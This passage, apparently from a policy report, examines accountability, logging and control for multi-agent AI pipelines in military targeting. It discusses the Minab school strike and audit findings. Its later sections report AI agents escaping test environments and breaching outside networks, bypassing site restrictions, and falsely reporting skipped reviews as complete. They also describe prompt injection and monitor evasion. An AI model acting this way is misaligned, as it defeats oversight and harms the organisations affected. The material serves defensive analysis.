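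The commander has to explain whether the agent's description could have been verified. If a patrol aircraft could have reached the vessel in five minutes and there were 15 to spare, the agent's confident description is a weak excuse for not sending the aircraft.

The senior officer who approved the pipeline has to explain what its tests had shown. If step 4 was known to invent an object in one night image out of 200, and the headquarters processed ten such images a night, the step would invent an object about once every 20 nights. An officer who had read that result could not call the invented gun unforeseeable. If nobody ran the test, whoever decided to field the pipeline without it would be accountable for that decision. The supplier would have to answer for any defect it knew about and concealed.

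None of these people meant to kill fishermen, so a war-crimes conviction is unlikely. US military law also makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, and commanders can impose lesser penalties. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges.

Several people therefore have different things to explain about the invented gun. They can deny responsibility most easily if nobody decided beforehand who had to check images, who could demand more time and who accepted the test results.

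### Which rules reach a pipeline that only recommends

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon's software to find and rank possible targets if an operator selects which ones to engage.

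These rules apply to weapon systems, so they do not normally cover a pipeline whose output goes to a commander. If the headquarters connected step 20 to an armed drone, the combined system could need senior approval. The directive is department policy, not statute, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those for testing. Depending on how the board interprets its powers, it could waive some of the directive's testing requirements.

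Legal reviews of weapons might also cover agent pipelines that support military decisions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Whether a decision support system counts as a means or method of warfare is disputed. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that states should review such systems because they can shape decisions about force without being weapons themselves.

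A state that reviews a pipeline still has to decide when to review it again. A missile design may stay the same for years, but a pipeline changes whenever its supplier updates the model or someone rewrites an agent's instructions. Kane and Chaudhry argue that, because of such changes, the old practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely is obsolete for generative AI.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, they endorsed the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In 2023, they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and it had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. Its draft definition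 covers systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes a pipeline that only recommends targets.

A US-led political declaration from 2023, which is not legally binding, explicitly covers decision support and calls for armed forces to use AI within a responsible human chain of command. The general law of war also applies to every attack, however the attacker found the target. But a pipeline that recommends thousands of targets may receive less specific scrutiny than a new type of missile.

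### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Lonsdorf (2026) reported for NPR in March that a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump later told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

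The school stood inside the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but the people who developed targets did not know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this partly to unconnected computer systems. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they still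 did not know who had failed to verify the data.

There may also have been fewer people looking for such mistakes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not attack. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

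AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people could have reviewed them in parallel. Their report does not establish that Claude proposed the school as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that points to outdated data and suggests Claude had no decisive role in choosing targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

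Some headlines go further than the evidence. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) summarises an unreleased review that reportedly named outdated intelligence, fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven as contributing factors. By contrast, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed during the war. Both accounts could be true, because if a database still listed the school as a naval building, software could work as designed and still recommend bombing it.

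According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike and said a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a human made the final decision. Both men may be right, but outsiders cannot tell from their statements what that person saw or how long they had to check it.

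The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish them. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish which record led to the strike, whether Maven relied on it or who approved the target. A UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

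The officials' account of Minab describes an old error that survived several layers of human review, which is the problem of many hands. Minab is not evidence that agent pipelines fail, because nothing published shows that an agent invented a fact or that a chain of agents selected the school. It does show that accountability can be missing for reasons unrelated to complex software, since the department had not published findings that investigators had delivered seven months earlier.

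### The October 2026 audit

In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon manages "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the CDAO, which also leads Agent Network, provides guidance and oversight, while the military services and defence agencies carry out the work. The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has been under the official in charge of research and engineering.

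The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, the central team, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished. The coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and had no charter setting out its responsibilities.

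GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects on target recognition and agentic AI. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). An Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

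GAO cautions that its ten cases do not represent the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, so the survey does not show how common these gaps are. The respondents answered in mid-2025, before Agent Network existed. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

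A commander remains responsible for an order when posts are empty, but fewer people are left to require tests, compare failures across projects or challenge a risky design. The White House has not filled that gap. Kane and Chaudhry note that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and lawful, one of its four pillars, but does not name an office responsible for it.

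### A record of who may authorise what

Officials cannot clearly assign responsibility for a system if they do not agree on what it is. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading companies define an AI agent and finds that they agree only that it must have some autonomy, and differ on whether it needs a language model, memory or the ability to learn. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey describes them as rudimentary agents. If the Pentagon orders "agentic capabilities" without further detail, one supplier could deliver a chatbot and another a system that acts on its own.

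Benjamin Jensen, the advocate of agent staffs, and two colleagues wrote the brief. They argue that evaluators should look beyond the model to how it changes a staff's work and authority, and propose six questions that the government should answer for every agentic system. Applied to the naval pipeline, the answers might look like this:

| CSIS question | Possible entry for the naval pipeline |
|---|---|
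| Where does the system sit in the work? | It collects reports, generates options and drafts orders, but does not transmit them |
| What can it start without approval? | Searches, assessments and drafts; the commander chooses an option and the watch officer releases the order |
| How do people and agents work together? | An orchestrator coordinates the agents; two people approve the results |
| Who is responsible when it acts? | The commander for the option, the watch officer for the final check, a named senior officer for fielding the system |
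| How do earlier design and work affect its outputs? | It relies on a vessel database that analysts last checked in March |
| Which human routines does it change? | Analysts no longer describe satellite images themselves |

CSIS would have suppliers map their products onto these categories and require the strictest tests for highly autonomous agents that use tools on critical systems. A buyer could then see whether a "planning assistant" can also send messages. The entry about the vessel database would show that somebody has to keep it current, the kind of duty that seems to have been neglected before the Minab strike.

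The brief says developers, operators, commanders or institutions could be responsible, but gives no rule for choosing among them. An entry that named all four would bring back the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. A single entry for a whole system could also hide an error by one agent, such as inventing facts at step 4, so a long pipeline may need separate entries for the steps whose errors could change an order.

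A badly written record could create a moral crumple zone. If it made the watch officer responsible for the accuracy of every order, headquarters could always blame that officer, who could not inspect the image or delay the strike. The record would be fairer if each entry also stated what information the named person receives, how much time they have, and whether they can stop the pipeline.

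## What logs record and what they can show

After a mistaken attack, investigators need to know the rules set before the mission about who could authorise what. They also need to know what each agent received, what it did and who approved the result, all of which a log can preserve. Finding the cause of a failure in the log is harder. In tests on civilian agents, even experts who had the whole record often disagreed about which step went wrong.

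### What a useful log contains

Agents may act differently on the same input, so investigators cannot count on reproducing a failure by rerunning the pipeline. The log therefore has to record what happened in the original run.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a practical template for such a record in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. For each run, they store the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. For each step, they store which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and the raw record of any tool calls. A military pipeline would also need to record the permissions each agent used, every human approval and the exact version of the AI model, since the supplier may update the model between runs.

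The log should also record the provenance, or source, of each fact. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each fact with its source, the time of observation, its uncertainty and the conclusions that depend on it. If a shipping notice turns out to be false, software can then find every conclusion that relied on it.

Suppose again that the vessel in the strait is a hostile patrol craft whose navy has posted a false notice describing it as a fishing boat. The log entry for step 8, where an agent assigns the vessel an identity, might look like this:

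| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 417, step 8 of 20, 02:14:07 to 02:14:09 |
| Agent and versions | Identity agent; model build 311; prompt version 14 |
| Message received | From step 7: three reports matched to one vessel |
| Sources of those reports | Own radar (position only); transponder signal (controlled by the vessel's crew); public shipping notice (unverified) |
| Tool call | Vessel database, search by transponder number: one match, "fishing boat", record last checked in March |
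| Permissions used | Read vessel database; write vessel identity |
| Output | "Fishing boat, high confidence", sent to step 9 |
| Human approval | None required at this step |
| Hash of previous entry | 9f3c07a1 |

An investigator can see from this entry that no independent source confirmed the identity, because the database match also depended on the transponder number. If the log contained only the agents' outputs, the investigator would see only "Fishing boat, high confidence".

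The log would have a separate entry for the commander's choice after step 16, with the option chosen, the information on the screen and the time taken. If the commander approved an option after nine seconds without opening the sources, the approval was probably a weak check. The entry could also protect a commander who had no way to open the sources.

Complete logs can become very large. Suppose a pipeline has 20 steps, and each step receives everything written before it and adds 1,000 words. The agents write 20,000 words in total, but a log that records every step's input and output in full contains 210,000. Storing each text once and referring to it by an identifier avoids most of this repetition.

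### Tampering and stolen identities

A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect a change. One common method uses hashes, short codes that software calculates from a text and that change if even one letter of it changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes "unverified" to "verified" in the entry for step 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored with step 6. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes. To make this detectable, the headquarters can regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the attacker cannot reach.

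Agents should not keep their own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records. The software around the agents can keep the logs instead. For example, Chen and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the model to copy every request and response, without changing the agents.

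An independent record is necessary because agents' reports about their own work can be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either reported that the review was complete or did not disclose that they had skipped files.

Tamper evidence gives little protection when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, because nobody alters the log and all the hashes still match. The cyber agencies describe an organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows an authorised agent using its own permissions, so the entries look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice the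 attack. An attacker who steals an agent's digital key leaves the same kind of record.

To expose this kind of attack, the log has to connect each action to the request that led to it. If the agent at step 18 changes the coordinates in an order, its entry should point back to the option the commander chose. A change that can't be traced to that choice would then stand out. The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own key, recording who delegated what to whom, and comparing agents' reports with records from independent monitoring systems.

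### Gaps that logging leaves

The agencies illustrate the accountability risks of fragmented records with an example in which several agents, each with a narrow view of the task, approve a payment by mistake. The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents.

Even a single log can have gaps. An agent may create further agents that operators do not see. A tool may run outside the monitored system, so the log records the request and the answer but not what happened in between. A model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the documents it received, and its output usually does not make this clear. The entry for step 8 lists the reports that the identity agent received, but it cannot prove which of them led the agent to write "fishing boat".

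The agencies recommend requiring agents to cite sources for their main claims and checking those citations against what the tools retrieved. They also advise monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has found that this reasoning does not fully record how a model reached its answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

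### Whether a complete log identifies the faulty step

Failure attribution is the search for the faulty step in a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 logs from failed runs by teams of agents. In each log, human experts marked the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. The best accuracy language models achieved was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

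The Who&When logs left out much of what the agents had received. Chen and colleagues used 220 failed runs to measure how much this information helps. A model given only the agents' outputs identified the right step 17% of the time. Adding the agents' inputs and the system's configuration raised this to 30%, and letting the model rerun the system from suspect steps raised it to 33%. The model still chose the wrong step in about two-thirds of cases.

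Finding where an error began in a long run remains difficult, even with newer models. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 complete logs with a median length of 145 steps. Its best method found the exact step where the error began in 24.1% of the logs and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a sample of 200 logs, switching the model behind this method from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score only from 27% to 30%.

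Models are better at finding errors in short runs. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 runs averaging between eight and nine agent steps. The best model found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. But even the strongest models tended to mark wrong steps as correct, which is a more dangerous mistake for a reviewer than marking correct steps as wrong.

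These scores treat one human answer as correct, although people often disagree. When two annotators independently labelled the same log for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, the answer depended on whether the agents should have searched the web before writing code. The paper argues that tests with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are. When models answered the same question several times, the range of their answers matched the experts' views well, though giving several answers also makes a match more likely.

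Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a faulty step. Suppose the agent at step 8 misidentifies the vessel, and a later agent assigned to verify the identity misses the mistake. *LongRCA Bench* would count step 8 as the faulty step because the error began there. Chen and colleagues would choose the verifier's step, because the run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the mistake. A more detailed log would not settle which definition to use. Engineers would probably want to fix both steps, while an inquiry into responsibility might treat them differently.

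High scores on this task can also mislead. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined logs in which other researchers had planted errors. In one set of 311 runs, a simple program that looked at each step in isolation found every planted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. The program could not compare steps, so it must have relied on telltale wording. Models trained on these logs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A military buyer should ask whether a supplier tested its diagnostic tool on natural failures or planted ones.

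Sometimes the software around the agents produces the faulty output. Wang and colleagues scanned the 58 Who&When logs from a hand-built team of agents and found that 26 runs had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed the orchestrator in four of those runs and another agent in the other 21. A military log should therefore cover the surrounding software too, especially because a commercial filter might block a request about an attack.

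### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Wang and colleagues also asked what could have stopped the failure in each of 95 failed runs by six systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When. For each run, they traced the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it and any attempt to correct it.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In a 20-step pipeline, that would be around step 4, while agents are still collecting reports. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup result that an agent had never obtained. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault came before the step the human experts had marked, often because a wrong assumption was already in the plan.

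In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Officials described a similar human failure before the Minab strike, when the people developing targets reportedly did not know what an analyst had found.

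Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs, but it never fully removed the error and partly removed it in only four. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept relying on the same false premise, so the problem returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls could have detected each fault and acted on it. More than one control could apply to a run.

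| Control | Possible use in the naval pipeline | Could have reached the fault | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Review evidence that the identity agent ignored | 74% | 12% |
| Task contract | Fix the goal, limits and required evidence before the run | 67% | 18% |
| Check against the outside world | Consult a second sensor before acting | 43% | 18% |
| Stopping rule | Halt agents that keep repeating themselves | 40% | 15% |
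| Provenance | Refuse to store a claim that has no source | 38% | 21% |
| Human review | Have an officer examine the evidence | 33% | 0% |

Restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it.

The study included only failed runs. When an agent notices contrary evidence and repairs an error, the run often succeeds and is therefore excluded. The results therefore don't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general, and it would be surprising if many of the responses in these runs had worked. They do show that when agents fail, the log often already contains the information needed to prevent the failure.

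Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often human annotators would agree with it. The fault it chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. The figures for controls are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. All the tasks were civilian questions or programming problems in closed test environments, and no people took part in the runs. Many of the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may make better use of contrary evidence.

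### Reading the log during a mission

Reading a log after an attack can help investigators prevent later ones. To prevent the attack itself, a person or program must read the log while the pipeline is running and be able to stop the pipeline. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a way to detect mistakes and trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show the value of timely repair. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond recovery. If nobody repairs errors, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and around half of the survivors still contain an error. If an error has a 25% chance of being repaired at each later step, about 60% survive. The percentages are invented, but they show that an error does not have to be caught immediately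 if it can still be corrected before an irreversible act.

Finding an error during a run is harder than finding it afterwards, because whoever is reading the log does not yet know that the run will fail. Xu and Gao report a test in which models read 163 logs of failed runs one turn at a time and had to raise an alarm when the error occurred. GPT-4.1 raised its first alarm at the right turn in 50% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 61%. These figures leave out false alarms on successful runs, and a watch officer might start to ignore a monitor that raises too many of them.

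If the naval pipeline produces its options in ten seconds, nobody can read 20 log entries before the options appear. A program could check each entry as it arrives and pause the pipeline if, for example, an identity rests only on sources that an adversary could control. The officer would then have one doubtful claim to examine instead of the whole log.

### Secrecy, allies and broken connections

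Military secrecy makes logs harder to use. In the naval pipeline, step 3 summarises intercepted radio traffic, so a complete log could reveal which signals the navy can intercept. The log would need to be classified at least as highly as the most secret report in it, and the supplier's engineers might not have clearance to read it. The navy could give them a version without the agents' inputs, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the faulty step much harder to find. The navy could also keep secret inputs in a separate store and put only their hashes in the main log. Investigators with clearance could then use the hashes to confirm that the stored reports were the same ones the agents had received.

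In coalition operations, a headquarters may be unable to trace a report to its origin. If an allied ship supplies a radar track, the headquarters' log may show only that the track came from an ally. The record of how the ally's software produced it remains on a system the headquarters cannot search. Before an operation, allies would need to agree on common identifiers for reports and on who may request the records behind them.

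Jamming can cut an uncrewed patrol boat off from headquarters for hours. The boat can store its log and send it later, with numbered entries so that investigators can tell whether any are missing. But the log may be lost if the boat sinks, and an enemy who captures the boat may be able to read it. While the connection is down, a monitor at headquarters cannot see a new error or send an order to stop. Any check that has to work during that time must run on the boat and be able to stop the boat from firing.

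## Limits on what agents may do

A check on board a patrol boat can stop it from firing only if the boat's software applies the check regardless of what the AI model outputs. Bounded autonomy extends this idea to a whole pipeline. Agents choose their own steps within limits enforced from outside the model. These limits reduce the harm when an agent judges badly or an attacker takes it over, but they do not improve the agent's judgement.

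### Limits in words and limits in software

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit in its prompt, the text containing the model's instructions. The headquarters in the strait could tell the agent at step 17 never to transmit an order. The model would probably comply, but a prompt injection could override the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

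A limit in software works whether or not the model follows its instructions. If the software that runs the agent has no function for transmitting orders, the agent cannot send one out of the headquarters, even if it tries repeatedly.

Written rules also have to anticipate the shortcuts an agent might find. The agencies give the example of an agent that is meant to keep a system running and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Few people would think to forbid this in a prompt, but an agent without permission to change the update settings could not do it, even if nobody had foreseen the problem. Prompts are still useful for explaining the limits, since an agent with this information wastes less time on requests that the software will refuse.

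### Limits for the naval pipeline

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the access its task requires. Designers often break this principle for convenience, for example by letting an email assistant write to any inbox. Strict limits also leave fewer permissions to exploit when someone tricks an agent into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

An allow list names the tools an agent may use and blocks everything else. A deny list blocks only what somebody has thought to forbid, so it is weaker against an agent that tries one route after another. Allow lists still need maintenance, because an old entry may give an agent access it no longer needs.

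The software should check permissions at every call, not just when the system starts. The agencies describe a customer-support system that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, access rights that expire when the job ends, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. If something fails, the system should fall back to a safe state, a simple behaviour that its designers chose in advance.

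The table applies these limits to the naval pipeline, first when it only advises and then when it also controls an armed, uncrewed patrol boat.

| Limit | Pipeline that advises | Pipeline that controls the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent at step 5 can read public notices and write one summary | The agent that plans the route cannot use the weapon |
| Permitted tools | The agent at step 10 can search two named databases | The boat accepts eight listed commands, and "fire" also needs an officer's digital key |
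| Check at each call | If the commander cancels an option, step 18 can no longer fill in its coordinates | The boat checks for current authority before every command |
| Separate read and write access | Steps 2 to 5 cannot write to the order queue, and step 20 cannot open outside documents | The agent that reads the camera cannot steer |
| Time and area limits | Access to intercepted radio traffic ends with the run | The boat cannot leave a marked area or act on an order more than ten minutes old |
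| Safe state | If the vessel database fails, step 8 records "identity unknown" | After a minute without contact, the boat locks its weapon and goes to a set anchorage |

Engineers have to consider what a permission lets an agent do as well as what it is called. For example, an agent with no transmit tool can still send orders to a patrol boat if it can edit a file that the boat reads for instructions.

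A safe state also has to suit the situation. A boat that stops when it loses contact could block a shipping lane, and a boat that goes to an anchorage leaves the supply ship without an escort. An adversary who knows the boat will leave can remove the escort by jamming its radio.

None of these limits would stop the agent at step 5 from summarising the false shipping notice. Limits therefore give less protection in a pipeline that advises people, because its errors cause harm when someone believes and acts on them.

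### How agents got around restrictions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its evaluations. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the networks of three organisations.

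Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. This description was false, and no software enforced the limit on internet access.

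Claude also got around restrictions in less serious ways, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed in October. It sometimes worked around a barrier to reach restricted data, and sometimes submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

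Software limits may still be useful despite these incidents. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox, a sealed environment for running tests, to reach outside resources. Models did exploit mistakes in how staff had configured it. Anthropic has since added a program that looks for escape attempts, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

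A headquarters should therefore expect agents to find gaps in the limits it sets, even when no attacker is involved. It also needs to check the limits on the system it is running, because the design documents may describe a barrier that nobody switched on. Nobody can tell from these incidents how often agents would do this in staff work, because many happened in tests that asked models to attack computer systems, and the models in Anthropic's July cases ran without the safeguards of released products.

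### Measuring control during a mission

With fixed limits, a commander knows what an agent cannot do, but not whether it is still following orders. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring this during a mission. It describes six ways people can lose control of military agents and defines a measure for each, from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure | Alert below |
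|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An agent interprets an instruction differently from what the operator meant | Agreement between intended and actual interpretations | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | An agent acknowledges a correction but hardly changes what it does | Change achieved as a share of the change ordered, compared with a target | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | An agent's own assessment outweighs the operator's | Closeness of their confidence levels on the point where they differ most | 0.6 |
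| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something that nobody can undo | Share of the "irreversibility budget" that remains | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | Time since the last confirmed update, scaled so that 1 means just updated | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until operators lose control of the group | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow orders | 0.7 |

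The control quality score is the lowest of the six measures:

Q = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The framework's control quality score reflects a serious failure in any one of its six measures, which an average could hide. If five measures are perfect and the sixth is 0.1, the score is 0.1, while the average is 0.85. As the score falls, the framework reduces what the agents may do.

| Score | Level | Response |
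|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Check more often and send more test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Allow only reversible actions and freeze the budget |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Hold position and require permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

The test commands are small, harmless corrections that an agent cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. For example, an operator might tell a drone to turn a spare sensor slightly. If the drone does not turn it, the commander learns of the problem before giving an order that matters.

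Sahoo also divides the work among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies. For instance, developers build the controls, and procurement agencies verify them before purchase. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because after a failure reviewers can compare what each party did with what it was supposed to do.

The framework requires software outside the agent to enforce the restrictions, so the agent cannot reason its way around them. But the paper explicitly describes removing tools only when the score falls below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.6, a rule allowing only reversible actions is a firm limit only if software also blocks irreversible ones.

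### A budget for irreversible actions

The irreversibility budget is meant to catch a series of actions that are minor individually but serious together. Each action a has a score s(a), from 0 if people can fully undo it to 1 if they cannot undo it at all. In Sahoo's examples, a database search that changes nothing scores 0 and transmitting permission to use a weapon scores 1. After t actions, the agent has used

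I(t) = s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₜ)

The commander sets the budget, B. When I(t) reaches B, the agent must pause until a person renews its authority.

Suppose the patrol boat in the strait has a budget of 1.0. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Score | Total used |
|---|---|---|
| Search the vessel database | 0 | 0 |
| Call the vessel by radio | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Move 2 km closer | 0.15 | 0.20 |
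| Aim a targeting radar at the vessel | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fire a warning shot | 0.70 | 1.30 |

Sahoo also wants agents to show operators their planned actions and the budget these would use, which gives a person the chance to intervene. But under the formula, the boat pauses only after it has fired, because the total was still 0.60 when it took the shot. It would be safer for the software to add the next action's score before allowing it. The warning shot would then take the total to 1.30, so the boat would have to stop and ask before firing.

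A large budget can also permit actions that should never happen without approval. In Sahoo's scenario, each drone has a budget of 5.0, so it can take five actions with the maximum score of 1 before it has to pause. Each action that scores near 1 needs approval, however much of the budget remains.

The scores are judgements, and officers may disagree about them. One might give the move towards the vessel 0.15 because the boat can turn back. Another might give it 0.60 because the opposing navy could respond by putting its missiles on alert. With the second score, the total would reach 1.05 when the boat aimed its radar, and the boat would pause before firing.

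A budget catches a harmful action split into parts only if the scores of the parts add up to at least the score of the whole. For example, if the software scores every move of 100 metres or less as 0, the boat can move 2 km closer in 20 moves without using any of its budget. Scoring the boat's total distance from its starting point would close this particular gap.

An action can also be split among several agents, so Sahoo adds a budget for the whole group. In the scenario, eight drones have individual budgets that total 40, but the group's budget is 25. If every drone used the same amount, the group would have to pause after each had used about 3.1.

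The budget does little to limit a pipeline that only advises, because almost all of the pipeline's steps search for information or write text and so score close to 0. The agent at step 8 could record a fishing boat as a missile boat without using any of the budget.

### The river-crossing scenario

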